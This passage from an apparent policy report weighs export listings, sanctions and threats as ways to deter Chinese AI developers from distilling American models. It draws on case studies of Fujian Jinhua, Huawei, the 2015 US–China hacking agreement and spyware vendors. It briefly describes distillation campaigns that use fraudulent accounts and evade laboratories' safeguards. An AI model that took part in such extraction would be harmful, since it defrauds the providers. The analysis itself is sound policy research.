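More than five years later, on 27 February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty after a non-jury trial. She ruled that prosecutors had failed to prove it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. By then the Justice Department had ended the China Initiative, under which it brought the case, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Jinhua said it had always operated within the law, Yicai Global reports.

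The listing did most of its harm to Jinhua years before a court examined the evidence, and the acquittal did not remove the company from the list. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, so Jinhua's acquittal does not show that Micron's secrets were never stolen. It also does not prove that BIS was wrong to list Jinhua, because a listing requires much less proof than a conviction.

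Washington could repeat this with distillers. If BIS listed a developer based on an American laboratory's confidential logs, the developer might wait years to see the evidence, or never see it. The date errors in the September advisory suggest that some of that evidence would not hold up at trial.

Jinhua has survived, though as a much smaller competitor than its backers had planned. By late 2024 it was reportedly selling DDR4, an older type of memory chip, at prices well below those of its South Korean rivals. The listing appears to have delayed it by years.

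The listing incapacitated Jinhua rather than deterring it, because the alleged theft had already happened and nobody publicly offered to restore Jinhua's supplies if it gave up the disputed designs. The listing could have deterred other companies from stealing designs, but there is no good way to count thefts that did not happen. Its timing would also be hard to reproduce in a distillation case. BIS acted before Jinhua had sold its chips in volume, whereas Moonshot had already published K3's weights when the White House accused it of distilling Fable 5.

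### Huawei: four years to recover

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019 for breaking US sanctions on Iran. Four months earlier, prosecutors had also accused Huawei of stealing trade secrets from T-Mobile and others. BIS kept adding Huawei affiliates to the list until April 2022, which shows that it can take years to restrict a large group one company at a time.

The listing alone did not cripple Huawei. Crosignani and colleagues note that Huawei became the world's largest smartphone manufacturer in 2020, the year after its listing. Huawei designed its own phone chips, and TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, made them in Taiwan. American rules did not yet cover most of what TSMC made for Huawei.

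BIS closed that gap in May 2020 and tightened the rule in August. A foreign factory now needed a licence to make chips for Huawei if it used American equipment or software, as every advanced factory did. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. Huawei's revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, but Huawei had sold it because it could no longer get enough chips for Honor phones.

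Huawei then recovered, with revenue of 704 billion yuan in 2023 and 862 billion in 2024, 3% below its peak. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre main chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. (Lower numbers mean more advanced chips.) TSMC had been making 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so Huawei was still years behind, but American officials had meant to stop China from making them at all.

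SMIC was itself on the Entity List. Under its listing, exporters could expect to be refused licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, according to Crosignani and colleagues. Many machines can make both older and newer chips, so they fell outside that rule. Chinese companies also bought lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch firm ASML for years before the Netherlands restricted those sales.

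Huawei now sells AI chips to developers accused of distillation, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, though it cannot make as many as Chinese customers want. The US gave Huawei a strong reason to develop these chips by cutting it off, and so reduced what other companies would lose if they were penalized too. The later ban on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China had a larger effect, because it left Huawei with little foreign competition there.

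Like Zhipu, Huawei was not publicly offered anything that would have made good conduct worthwhile. It put its effort into finding substitutes, as one would expect of a company with no clear way off the list.

### How listed companies fare on average

These three famous cases may not be typical. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied a larger group in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found 1,227 Chinese companies on the Entity List and analysed the 149 with enough financial data, covering 2012 to 2024.

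Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how each listed company changed after its listing with how similar unlisted companies changed over the same period. If revenue grew by 2% at listed companies and 20% at comparable unlisted ones, the gap would be the estimated effect of the listing.

| Outcome | First year after listing | Average over five years | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −35% | −58% | −82% |
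| Employment | −17% | −33% | −64% |
| Total assets | – | −36% | – |
| Cash | – | −51% | – |

Profit did not change significantly, and neither did the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listed companies shrink but generally survive. They suggest that revenue may fall because the companies make worse products without American parts, because customers see them as risky, or because they can't make enough to fill their orders. Revenue fell fastest among electronics and computer companies.

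The true falls may be smaller than those in the table. The estimates come from a model that uses logarithms, and the paper does not state whether the coefficients were converted to percentages. If they were not, a reported fall of 58% is really about 44%, and one of 82% is about 56%, which would still be heavy losses.

The sample also excludes companies with less than three years of data after their listing. It therefore misses those that collapsed quickly and makes survival look more common than it is. The fifth-year results come only from companies listed before 2020. Albertson and colleagues also could not tell whether listed companies set up new ones to get around the restrictions. If a company moved its business to an unlisted affiliate, its reported revenue would collapse even if the group's business continued much as before. Many of the listed companies were also subject to broader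 chip controls from 2022, which may have hurt them more than the companies in the comparison group.

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025, its first year on the list, while the typical company in the study lost about a third of its revenue in its first year. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was close to the 700 million yuan that the study's listed companies averaged before their listings. One company can't disprove an average, and demand for AI was rising so quickly that Zhipu might have grown even faster without the listing. Still, its growth suggests that a penalty designed for makers of physical goods does less harm to a company that sells AI services over the internet.

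Listed companies also seem to do more research. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies that found increases in innovation, research spending or patents after a listing. A fifth found that affected Chinese companies raised their research spending by roughly half after a 2007 rule restricted exports with possible military uses. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company may file many without replacing the part it lost. But the results fit Huawei's history and support the criticism that controls push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. None of these studies measured misconduct, so they don't show whether listed companies that did more research also copied less.

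Another study that Albertson and colleagues cite found that Chinese subsidies worked better for companies on the Entity List, apparently because being listed was a signal that helped them raise money. A listing may attract Chinese investors even as it deters American suppliers, which could help explain why Zhipu was able to sell shares in Hong Kong within a year of being added to the Entity List.

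### What listings cost American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues, from the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts, studied American suppliers of Chinese firms on BIS's lists, which include the Entity List and two less severe ones. They identified these suppliers from a database of supply relationships and compared them with similar American exporters to China for three years before and after each listing.

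The American suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% relative to expectations in the weeks after a customer was listed. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all 156 suppliers about $130 billion. Over the next three years, their revenue fell 8.6% and their employment fell 6.6% relative to the comparison group. The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

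Such losses lead American companies to lobby against penalties, which makes threats of penalties less believable. This should weaken threats against distillers less than it weakened those against Huawei, because American chipmakers have already lost most of the business that a new listing would take away.

The American suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with these customers than the comparison group did, and formed at least 60% fewer relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that other customers would be listed next, or would pass restricted goods on to the listed ones.

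This caution helps BIS enforce a listing, but it also means that every listing slightly weakens deterrence for companies not yet listed. An unlisted developer that has never distilled anything may lose suppliers because of what another Chinese company did, which leaves it with less to lose if it starts distilling and is listed itself.

The listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue also rose at their existing non-American suppliers, particularly those based in countries allied with the US.

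A company can replace every supplier and still end up with worse or more expensive parts, so this could be consistent with the large losses that Albertson and colleagues found. The samples also differ, since Crosignani and colleagues could trace supply relationships for only 92 of the Chinese organisations on the lists, and these were probably larger and better connected than most.

### Whether a model developer depends on America in the same way

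The hardware companies suffered most when they needed a continuing supply of something that only firms bound by American rules could provide and that would take years to replace.

| Company | What it lost | Replacement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | American parts and software | None at short notice | Announced it was shutting down within weeks |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | American machines and the engineers who maintained them | Very few other makers | Factory stalled |
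| Huawei, 2019 | Direct American supplies | TSMC could still make its chips | Kept growing into 2020 |
| Huawei, 2020 | Chips from foreign factories using American technology | SMIC, after about three years | Revenue fell 29%, then recovered |
| Zhipu, 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chips | Huawei chips and rented chips | Revenue rose 132% that year |

Unlike the components ZTE used up, the chips an AI developer already owns will run for years without further permission from Washington. A listing would therefore delay the developer's next large model more than it would harm the service it sells today. Most of what it needs besides chips, including engineers and electricity, is available in China, and much of its software is open source and outside American export rules.

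Rented chips are more like ZTE's components, because the owner can cut off access at any time. That makes Moonshot the developer most like ZTE. BIS could recreate the terms it gave ZTE in 2016 by issuing short licences under the November rule and renewing them only while Moonshot refrained from distillation. It would have to do so before Moonshot moved to Chinese chips.

A threat can deter a company only if the company knows about it in advance, but advance notice also gives the company time to prepare. In its 2016 notice on ZTE, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it does not announce listings beforehand because companies would hurry to buy what they needed or set up aliases. When Bessent warned Chinese developers in a July post to stop distilling, he also gave them months to stock up on chips and find other suppliers. This is less of a problem when the threat is to cut off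 rented chips, since a company can't stockpile computing time.

The teacher model itself may be the hardest thing for a distiller to replace. No Chinese supplier can offer Claude's reasoning, just as none could offer Jinhua some of the machines it needed. But a listing may not stop an American laboratory from answering a listed firm's prompts. The effect of the laboratories' own defences is therefore closer than that of a listing to what happened to Jinhua, when the engineers left and the machines became useless.

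Jinhua's equipment suppliers all left at about the same time because the same rule applied to all of them. AI laboratories decide on their defences separately, and Zhipu allegedly switched to another company's model when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results. The services ban that CNAS proposes would put every American provider under one rule, but each provider would still have to recognise its customers. Jinhua's suppliers knew who their customer was because they worked in its factory, while a laboratory may see only a new account and an address in Singapore.

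## The 2015 threat of sanctions over Chinese commercial hacking

In late August 2015, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacked trade secrets. Less than four weeks later, China promised not to steal such secrets for commercial gain, and the administration withheld the sanctions. By the following summer, a leading security company was detecting about 90% fewer Chinese intrusions than two years earlier. The precedent for deterring distillation with a threat alone is weaker than this sequence suggests, because the intrusions had begun to fall more than a year before the threat and the US later accused China of breaking its promise.

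### From indictments to a promise

The US began with criminal charges on 19 May 2014, when it accused five officers from Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) of hacking five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014).

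The officers could avoid trial by staying in China, but Canadian police arrested Su Bin, who worked for a small aerospace firm, in June 2014 at the request of the US. He had told Chinese military hackers which files about American military aircraft to take. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a law journal article on US charges against state-backed hackers, cites later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest even more seriously than the officers' indictment.

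On 1 April 2015, President Obama signed *Executive Order 13694* (White House, 2015), which made sanctions possible. It let the Treasury block the property of anyone responsible for a significant theft of trade secrets by hacking. It also covered companies that knowingly used secrets someone else had stolen. A PLA officer presumably had little property in the United States, but a large Chinese company might have a lot. The order defines misappropriation to include obtaining something "under false pretenses", which would fit a distiller's fraudulent accounts fairly well. The government would still have to show that a model's outputs were trade secrets.

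The threat became specific at the end of August. In *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft*, Paletta and Davis (2015) reported that officials expected to target about five companies but had not made a final decision. Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that the decision could come within two weeks. Unlike Bessent's threat of July 2026, this one came with a date by which Beijing would want the matter settled, because Xi Jinping was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit.

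Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks from 9 to 12 September. A few days later, Hackett (2015) reported in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* that the administration had shelved the sanctions but might still use them later. One anonymous official gave "substantial agreement" on cybersecurity as the reason, while another said the two governments wanted to avoid spoiling Xi's visit.

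On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". According to Burke's *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021), no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between spying for companies and spying for national security. Brookings' *To hack or not to hack* notes that Xi didn't have to admit anything, because he had already told the Wall Street Journal that his government did not steal commercial secrets. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to review the results twice a year. Two months later, the G20 countries adopted almost the same promise.

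Obama maintained the threat of sanctions. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said he would use them against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively" and would watch whether China's actions matched its words.

### What FireEye counted

The best public data on what the hackers did next comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American network security company, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 cases in which a group got into a victim's network remotely, 182 of them on American organisations' networks. It attributed these intrusions by comparing the hackers' tools, working hours, language settings and choice of targets.

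FireEye's monthly chart shows more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The number of active groups also fell. FireEye tracked 60 to 70 groups in 2013, but only 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

FireEye stresses that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It also saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and suggests that China may have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, a wire report carried by NDTV, calls that drop the most dramatic of the two years.

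FireEye's figures covered only its customers' networks and those of victims who hired it to investigate. The blog emptywheel objected that the company didn't show where the decline had occurred, and that recent counts might rise as more victims discovered old intrusions. Discovery can take years, so the May 2016 count, which FireEye published that June, was almost certainly too low. But late discovery can't easily explain a decline that began two years earlier. FireEye also sold protection against Chinese hackers, so it had no commercial reason to report fewer of them. Anthropic's claim of a 90% to 99% fall in extraction, by contrast, makes its own defences look good.

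The intrusions that continued did not clearly break the promise. FireEye describes ten cases from late 2015 to mid-2016, at companies that included semiconductor makers and an aerospace firm. The hackers stole passwords, installed backdoors and collected files, but FireEye does not report seeing trade secrets leave any of the networks after the promise. Some of the files concerned navigation or military technology, which a government could want for its armed forces as well as its companies.

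### Why the intrusions fell

The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, though it may have added to it.

| Explanation | When it began | Could it have started the fall in mid-2014? | Could it have added to the fall in 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of the hackers | February 2013 | Partly, but intrusions were still frequent 14 months later | Perhaps |
| Indictments | May 2014 | Yes | Yes |
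| Xi's anti-corruption campaign and military reforms | From January 2013; PLA reorganised in December 2015 | Partly | Yes |
| Threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | No | Yes |
| A move to hackers who were harder to detect | Unclear | Yes, though theft would have fallen less than the count | Yes |

The indictments fit the timing best. In November 2015, current and former US officials told the Washington Post that the PLA had "not substantially reengaged" in commercial hacking since the charges, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). The officials had an interest in praising American policy, but they may have seen intelligence that FireEye hadn't.

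It is less clear why the charges would have had such a large effect. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) point out in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that the accused officers lost little beyond the freedom to travel, while China gained billions of dollars from hacking. Beijing may have seen the charges as a warning of worse to come, and Su Bin's arrest a month later would have supported that reading. If so, the indictments themselves worked partly as a threat.

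Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends, possibly including officers who stole secrets for companies on the side. The PLA's main hacking department probably turned from commercial targets to military ones after 2015, according to The Strategist, a website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. But China did not reorganise its military cyber units until 31 December 2015, about 18 months after the decline began.

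Some of the theft probably shifted to other hackers instead of stopping. By late 2015, some officials and private analysts saw evidence that China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, was still stealing commercial secrets on a significant scale, according to the Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry*. A founder of the security company CrowdStrike says in CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency* that the ministry's hackers "were always better technically than the PLA". If they took over work from the PLA, FireEye would have detected fewer intrusions even if China was stealing nearly as much. FireEye saw no coordinated change of tactics across the groups it tracked, but it could only study hackers it had detected.

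There is stronger evidence that the threat led to China's promise than that it caused the decline in hacking. Beijing sent Meng to Washington less than two weeks after the newspaper reports and accepted a rule it had never accepted before. Soon afterwards, the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether this was a real breakthrough or a tactical move to avoid sanctions and protect the summit. Later events suggest it was tactical, although a tactical promise could still have reduced theft for a while.

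### How long the promise held

Indictments are a slow way to learn whether theft continued, because they often cover conduct from years earlier. Only two of the main hacking cases the US made public in 2017 and 2018 alleged theft after September 2015.

| Made public | Accused | Alleged activity | Any of it after the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Yu Pingan, a Chinese national | April 2011 to January 2014 | No |
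| November 2017 | Three employees of Boyusec, a security firm | 2011 to May 2017 | Yes |
| October 2018 | Officers of the Ministry of State Security in Jiangsu and hackers they recruited | January 2010 to May 2015 | No |
| December 2018 | Two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security | 2006 to 2018 | Yes |

The Boyusec case tested the arrangement for requesting help. American officials asked China in October 2017 to help stop the firm and got "no meaningful response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Hacking*. Boyusec disbanded within about a month. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the firm, though researchers had linked it to the Ministry of State Security. The promise covered only theft that a government conducted or knowingly supported, so the charges alone did not show that China had broken it.

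In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that intrusions serving Chinese industrial policy "continue", and the government used the findings to justify tariffs. But according to The Strategist, most of the thefts described in the findings took place before 2015. They therefore show why the US wanted a promise from China more clearly than whether China kept it.

The December 2018 indictment was stronger. The hackers had allegedly broken into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which could give them access to hundreds of clients. According to *Persistent Enforcement*, the US used this indictment to formally accuse China of violating the 2015 agreement for the first time, and twelve allies issued their own condemnations. Counting intrusions can mislead, since one such break-in may expose more secrets than dozens of ordinary ones.

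Later assessments agree that theft continued but disagree on how far it fell. Experts told the journalist Eric Geller that it dropped significantly after the agreement and then returned to its earlier pace as trade tensions grew. Goldsmith and Williams accept that the volume fell for a time but attribute this mainly to stealthier hacking and Xi's reforms. They call the indictment strategy a "magnificent failure". That verdict seems too harsh about the strategy's effect on the PLA, whose hackers appear to have pulled back, but it is fair if the aim was to end commercial theft by the Chinese state.

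Burke suggests several reasons the promise didn't last. Xi may never have meant to keep it, or may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended with his presidency. The two leaders also never defined the line between commercial and security spying. A Chinese official could justify stealing aircraft or energy technology as a matter of national security, even if a company later sold products based on it. The Trump administration made the distinction even less clear by describing economic security as part of national security.

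The US also failed to carry out its threat when it believed China had broken the promise. Goldsmith and Williams report that by the end of 2018 the US had used cyber sanctions against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but not against China for commercial theft. The Trump administration considered adding financial sanctions to the December 2018 charges, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them to protect trade talks. Beijing's estimate of p1, the chance of a penalty for continuing, may have been high just before Xi's visit, but three years without such sanctions gave it good reason to lower that estimate.

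### How distillation differs

Much of the hacking in 2015 came from soldiers, whom Xi could order to stop, whereas distillation campaigns come from companies with their own reasons to continue. Even in 2015, China's control was incomplete. Obama said Xi had told him that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and the groups FireEye tracked included contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers. Hacking declined most clearly in the army, while Boyusec, a private company, allegedly continued for 20 months after the promise. This is only one company, but it suggests that a promise from Beijing might not quickly change what Moonshot or DeepSeek does.

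Beijing could still put heavy pressure on its AI developers, because they depend on its regulators. The bigger obstacle is that China defends distillation as a standard technique. Xi could renounce commercial hacking in 2015 without changing his public position, because he had always denied that his government did it. A promise to stop distillation would mean accepting the American view of a practice that Chinese policy encourages.

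A threat should work better against distillers in one respect, because the AI developer that runs a distillation campaign collects the data, benefits from it and would suffer the penalty itself. The US could therefore influence the developer directly, if the developer has enough to lose. The 2015 sanctions would have fallen on companies that used stolen secrets, but soldiers did much of the stealing, so the threat depended on Beijing caring enough about those companies to restrain the army.

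But the 2015 case gives Chinese developers a reason to doubt new threats. The US shelved its sanctions before one summit and blocked them again during trade talks, much as it later held back from listing DeepSeek. In 2015 it at least got a public promise in return. Goldsmith and Williams argue that publicising thefts without punishing them makes a country look defenceless and invites more thefts. The distillation accusations made since February 2026 could have the same effect.

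The US might make more progress by asking Beijing for a narrower rule. China has reportedly said it is open to acting against intellectual property theft, so the two governments could try to agree to ban the use of forged identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, without settling whether distillation itself is wrong. This rule would be clearer than the 2015 promise, because whether an identity document is forged does not depend on whether the model serves an army or a company. It would not cover developers that buy transcripts from vendors instead of opening accounts, unless it also applied to data obtained through fraud.

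## NSO Group: listing a firm that sells spyware

The United States has already used the Entity List and blocking sanctions against companies that sell hacking software. In November 2021, BIS listed the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, which then defaulted on its debts and lost its owners. But in 2026 researchers were still finding traces of NSO's Pegasus spyware on victims' phones.

NSO licenses its Pegasus spyware to governments. Pegasus gives its operator access to a phone's messages, files, microphone and camera, sometimes without the owner clicking on anything. NSO's business resembles distillation more closely than ZTE's or Jinhua's did. It sells software, so it needs capital and access to American technology more than a steady supply of imported parts. The conduct is also covert, and resellers help hide who is dealing with whom.

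An AI developer runs its own distillation campaign, while NSO's customers choose whom to spy on. NSO has long said that only its customers operate Pegasus and that it can't see what they collect. In December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had full access to what the previous government had collected by spying on him and others, as Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*. NSO did not respond to requests for comment. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the delivery and relay infrastructure and monitors customers' systems. If Amnesty is right, NSO could do a lot to stop abuses, so threatening the company makes sense.

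### What happened to NSO after the listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed NSO together with Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker. In *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), it said that foreign governments had used the two companies' products to target officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. BIS set the usual presumption of denial for licences and did not say in the announcement what either company could do to get off the list.

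Lenders reacted within days. By 12 November, traders were quoting an NSO loan with a face value of over $300 million at 70 cents on the dollar, and the company's newly named chief executive had quit, according to Bloomberg's *Spyware Firm NSO Drops Deeper Into Distress After CEO Exit* (2021). Ten days later, the rating agency Moody's cut NSO to eight levels below investment grade and warned that it could default on around $500 million of debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Spyware Firm NSO Seen at Risk of Default as Sales Drop* (2021). According to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*, NSO did default, it laid off about 100 people in 2022, and its creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023.

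The listing was not the only cause. NSO had $29 million in cash in June 2021, even after drawing all of its $30 million credit line, according to Globes' *Moody's: NSO at growing risk of default*. It was also spending millions on lawsuits, including one that WhatsApp filed in 2019 over spyware attacks on about 1,400 of its users.

The listing seems to have frightened NSO's lenders and customers, although it didn't forbid anyone to lend to NSO or buy from it. Zhipu suffered nothing similar and sold shares in Hong Kong within a year of being added to the Entity List, whereas NSO depended on Western creditors such as Credit Suisse. How much a listing harms a software company may depend largely on who finances the company.

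Figures NSO disclosed during the WhatsApp trial in 2025 show that the company was weakened but still operating. It lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and its bank balance fell from $8.8 million to $5.1 million, according to the Israeli business site CTech. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that it was struggling to stay in business. He had a reason to make NSO look poor, because the jury was deciding how much NSO should pay WhatsApp.

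But NSO and its parent still had 350 to 380 employees and spent around $10 million a month, according to *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. If it spent at that rate in 2024 and lost $12 million, it must have taken in about $108 million. Its research spending rose from $52 million in 2023 to $59 million in 2024, according to a summary by AllMind. The same summary lists a standard price of $7 million for European governments. Some governments reportedly paid several times that, so NSO could survive on a few customers.

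Pegasus also stayed in use after the listing. In July 2026, the research group Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, while he was serving on the committee of inquiry into spyware that Parliament set up in 2022 (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*). *Israeli spyware targeted Belgrade university rector amid Serbia protests* (EUalive, 2026) reports that an attacker infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of Belgrade's university, during protests in Serbia in 2026. These cases show that governments could still use Pegasus against politicians and academics, but not whether they did so more or less often than before.

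### How NSO tried to get off the list

NSO spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbying between 2020 and 2024, little more than one European customer's standard fee, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). NSO sought a meeting with President Biden's national security adviser and tried to have the listing discussed when Biden met Israel's prime minister in 2022, but neither effort succeeded.

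Investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, then bought NSO, and in November 2025 the company named David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as its chairman. Friedman hopes to sell to American police forces and other agencies. Jacobs reports in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* that Friedman calls NSO "a far more careful company" than it was five or six years ago.

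Panagiotopoulos suggests that American ownership could make the listing redundant, because the Entity List covers only foreign companies. That might be true if NSO moved its business into an American company, but new shareholders alone would not remove the Israeli company from the list.

NSO clearly wanted to be taken off the list, so the listing gave Washington some influence over it. But BIS published no criteria for removal that NSO could meet by reducing abuses, and the company put its effort into lobbying and new leadership. A court order has since tied a penalty more closely to NSO's conduct. In October 2025, the judge in the WhatsApp case cut the damages from $167 million to $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO said it would appeal.

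### What blocking sanctions added against Intellexa

Intellexa, which sells Predator spyware, was founded by Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence official. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes the company as a "complex web of holding companies and vendors". BIS put Intellexa on the Entity List in 2023. The Treasury also began imposing blocking sanctions on it in March 2024, and these eventually covered seven people connected with it. The US government alleged that Intellexa's software had been used to spy on American officials, journalists and policy experts, according to *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (Newsmax, 2025).

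An Entity listing doesn't forbid Americans to invest in the listed firm, so Simonds's group could buy NSO. Candiru, now renamed Saito Tech, hired a law firm and a lobbying firm to get it off the Entity List. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Candiru was still listed in April 2025, when the American firm Integrity Partners bought it for $30 million. Intellexa was under blocking sanctions, so no American could have bought it without permission from the Treasury.

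The sanctions also affected executives personally, but executives could get off the list. In December 2025, the Treasury removed three people who had petitioned. A US official said each had shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. The Treasury thus rewarded a change in conduct, which BIS had never publicly offered to do for NSO.

Checking that someone has really left such a network is difficult. The US had accused one of the three, Sara Hamou, of providing managerial services to Intellexa. On 26 February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including Dilian, of offences such as illegal access to computer systems, according to Rijtano's *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (2026). Hamou was also convicted and sentenced to eight years at first instance, according to Dnews' *Ολική επαναφορά της Intellexa με νέα υπόθεση ψηφιακής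 κατασκοπείας* (2026). The case concerned earlier spying in Greece, so it doesn't contradict the Treasury's finding that she had since moved away from Intellexa.

But in October, Citizen Lab reported that a company in the British Virgin Islands had owned shares in Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that allegedly helped deliver spyware through online advertisements. The company held the shares from 2020 until March 2026. According to Dnews, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz had previously identified Hamou as a member of the company's management. Citizen Lab did not show that she or Intellexa took part in the attacks. Even so, an investigator would have to trace connections like this one before certifying that someone had left the business.

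Intellexa's Predator spyware remained in use after the company's Entity listing. Amnesty found that a government customer used it in 2024 to hack the phone of Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido (Busola, *How Intellexa's Predator Spyware Hacked an Angolan Journalist's iPhone*, 2026). The hack happened around the time of the blocking sanctions, so it is weaker evidence about their effect. Some of the web domains that Amnesty linked to Predator in Angola had been active since March 2023. In 2025, Amnesty also found evidence that Intellexa had kept the ability to access its customers' systems remotely. No public count shows whether Predator infections fell after the sanctions.

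### The spyware market after the listings

NSO's decline may not have helped phone users, because other companies could supply similar spyware. Shohat testified in August 2024 that competitors had developed capabilities like the one at issue in the WhatsApp case since 2019, according to Courthouse News. Jim Lewis, a cyber policy expert, told The Record that NSO's talent would build the same products elsewhere. He compared penalising one company to plugging one hole in a boat that had ten.

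The most systematic data comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *Mythical Beasts*, Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) recorded 561 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware trade across 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, up from 435 in the previous edition. They conclude that the market is growing.

Their count is weak evidence for that. Of the 130 names they added, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors, and only four were spyware vendors. They date 43 of the additions to 2024, but many of the other 87 already existed and the researchers had missed them. They also assumed that a business was still active in 2024 if they found no evidence either way, so they would have counted a company that had quietly closed as active. The data do at least show that the trade survived the listings, and that vendors kept changing their names and moving between jurisdictions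 much as before.

More strikingly, the number of US investors rose from 11 to 31 in a year, and the United States overtook Israel as the largest source of investors in the sample. One of them, AE Industrial Partners, bought the Israeli vendor Paragon in late 2024. Eight private equity and venture firms had joined a pledge in May 2024 not to invest in abusive spyware, but their view was evidently not widely shared.

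Graham and colleagues think this money undermines US policy. Lawfare argues that it could give Washington more control over the industry. Paragon's conduct offers some support for Lawfare's view. The company had a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and from 2023 to 2025 it spent at least $380,000 on lobbying, reportedly to remain in Washington's "good graces". When a scandal broke in early 2025 over the use of its spyware against Italian journalists and activists, Paragon cut ties with its Italian customers.

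Paragon, an unlisted company with American customers to lose, therefore took at least one costly step after an abuse. But it had presented itself as an ethical vendor since 2019, before BIS listed NSO, and it acted in Italy only after the scandal became public. Fear of a listing may have contributed to that step, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Access through Singapore

The Atlantic Council argued in a July 2026 commentary that AI policy was repeating the mistakes of spyware policy. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, but others never joined and some members enforced the rules loosely, so vendors set up wherever the rules were weakest. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, created a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. The Council expects AI controls based on named companies and countries to fail in the same way.

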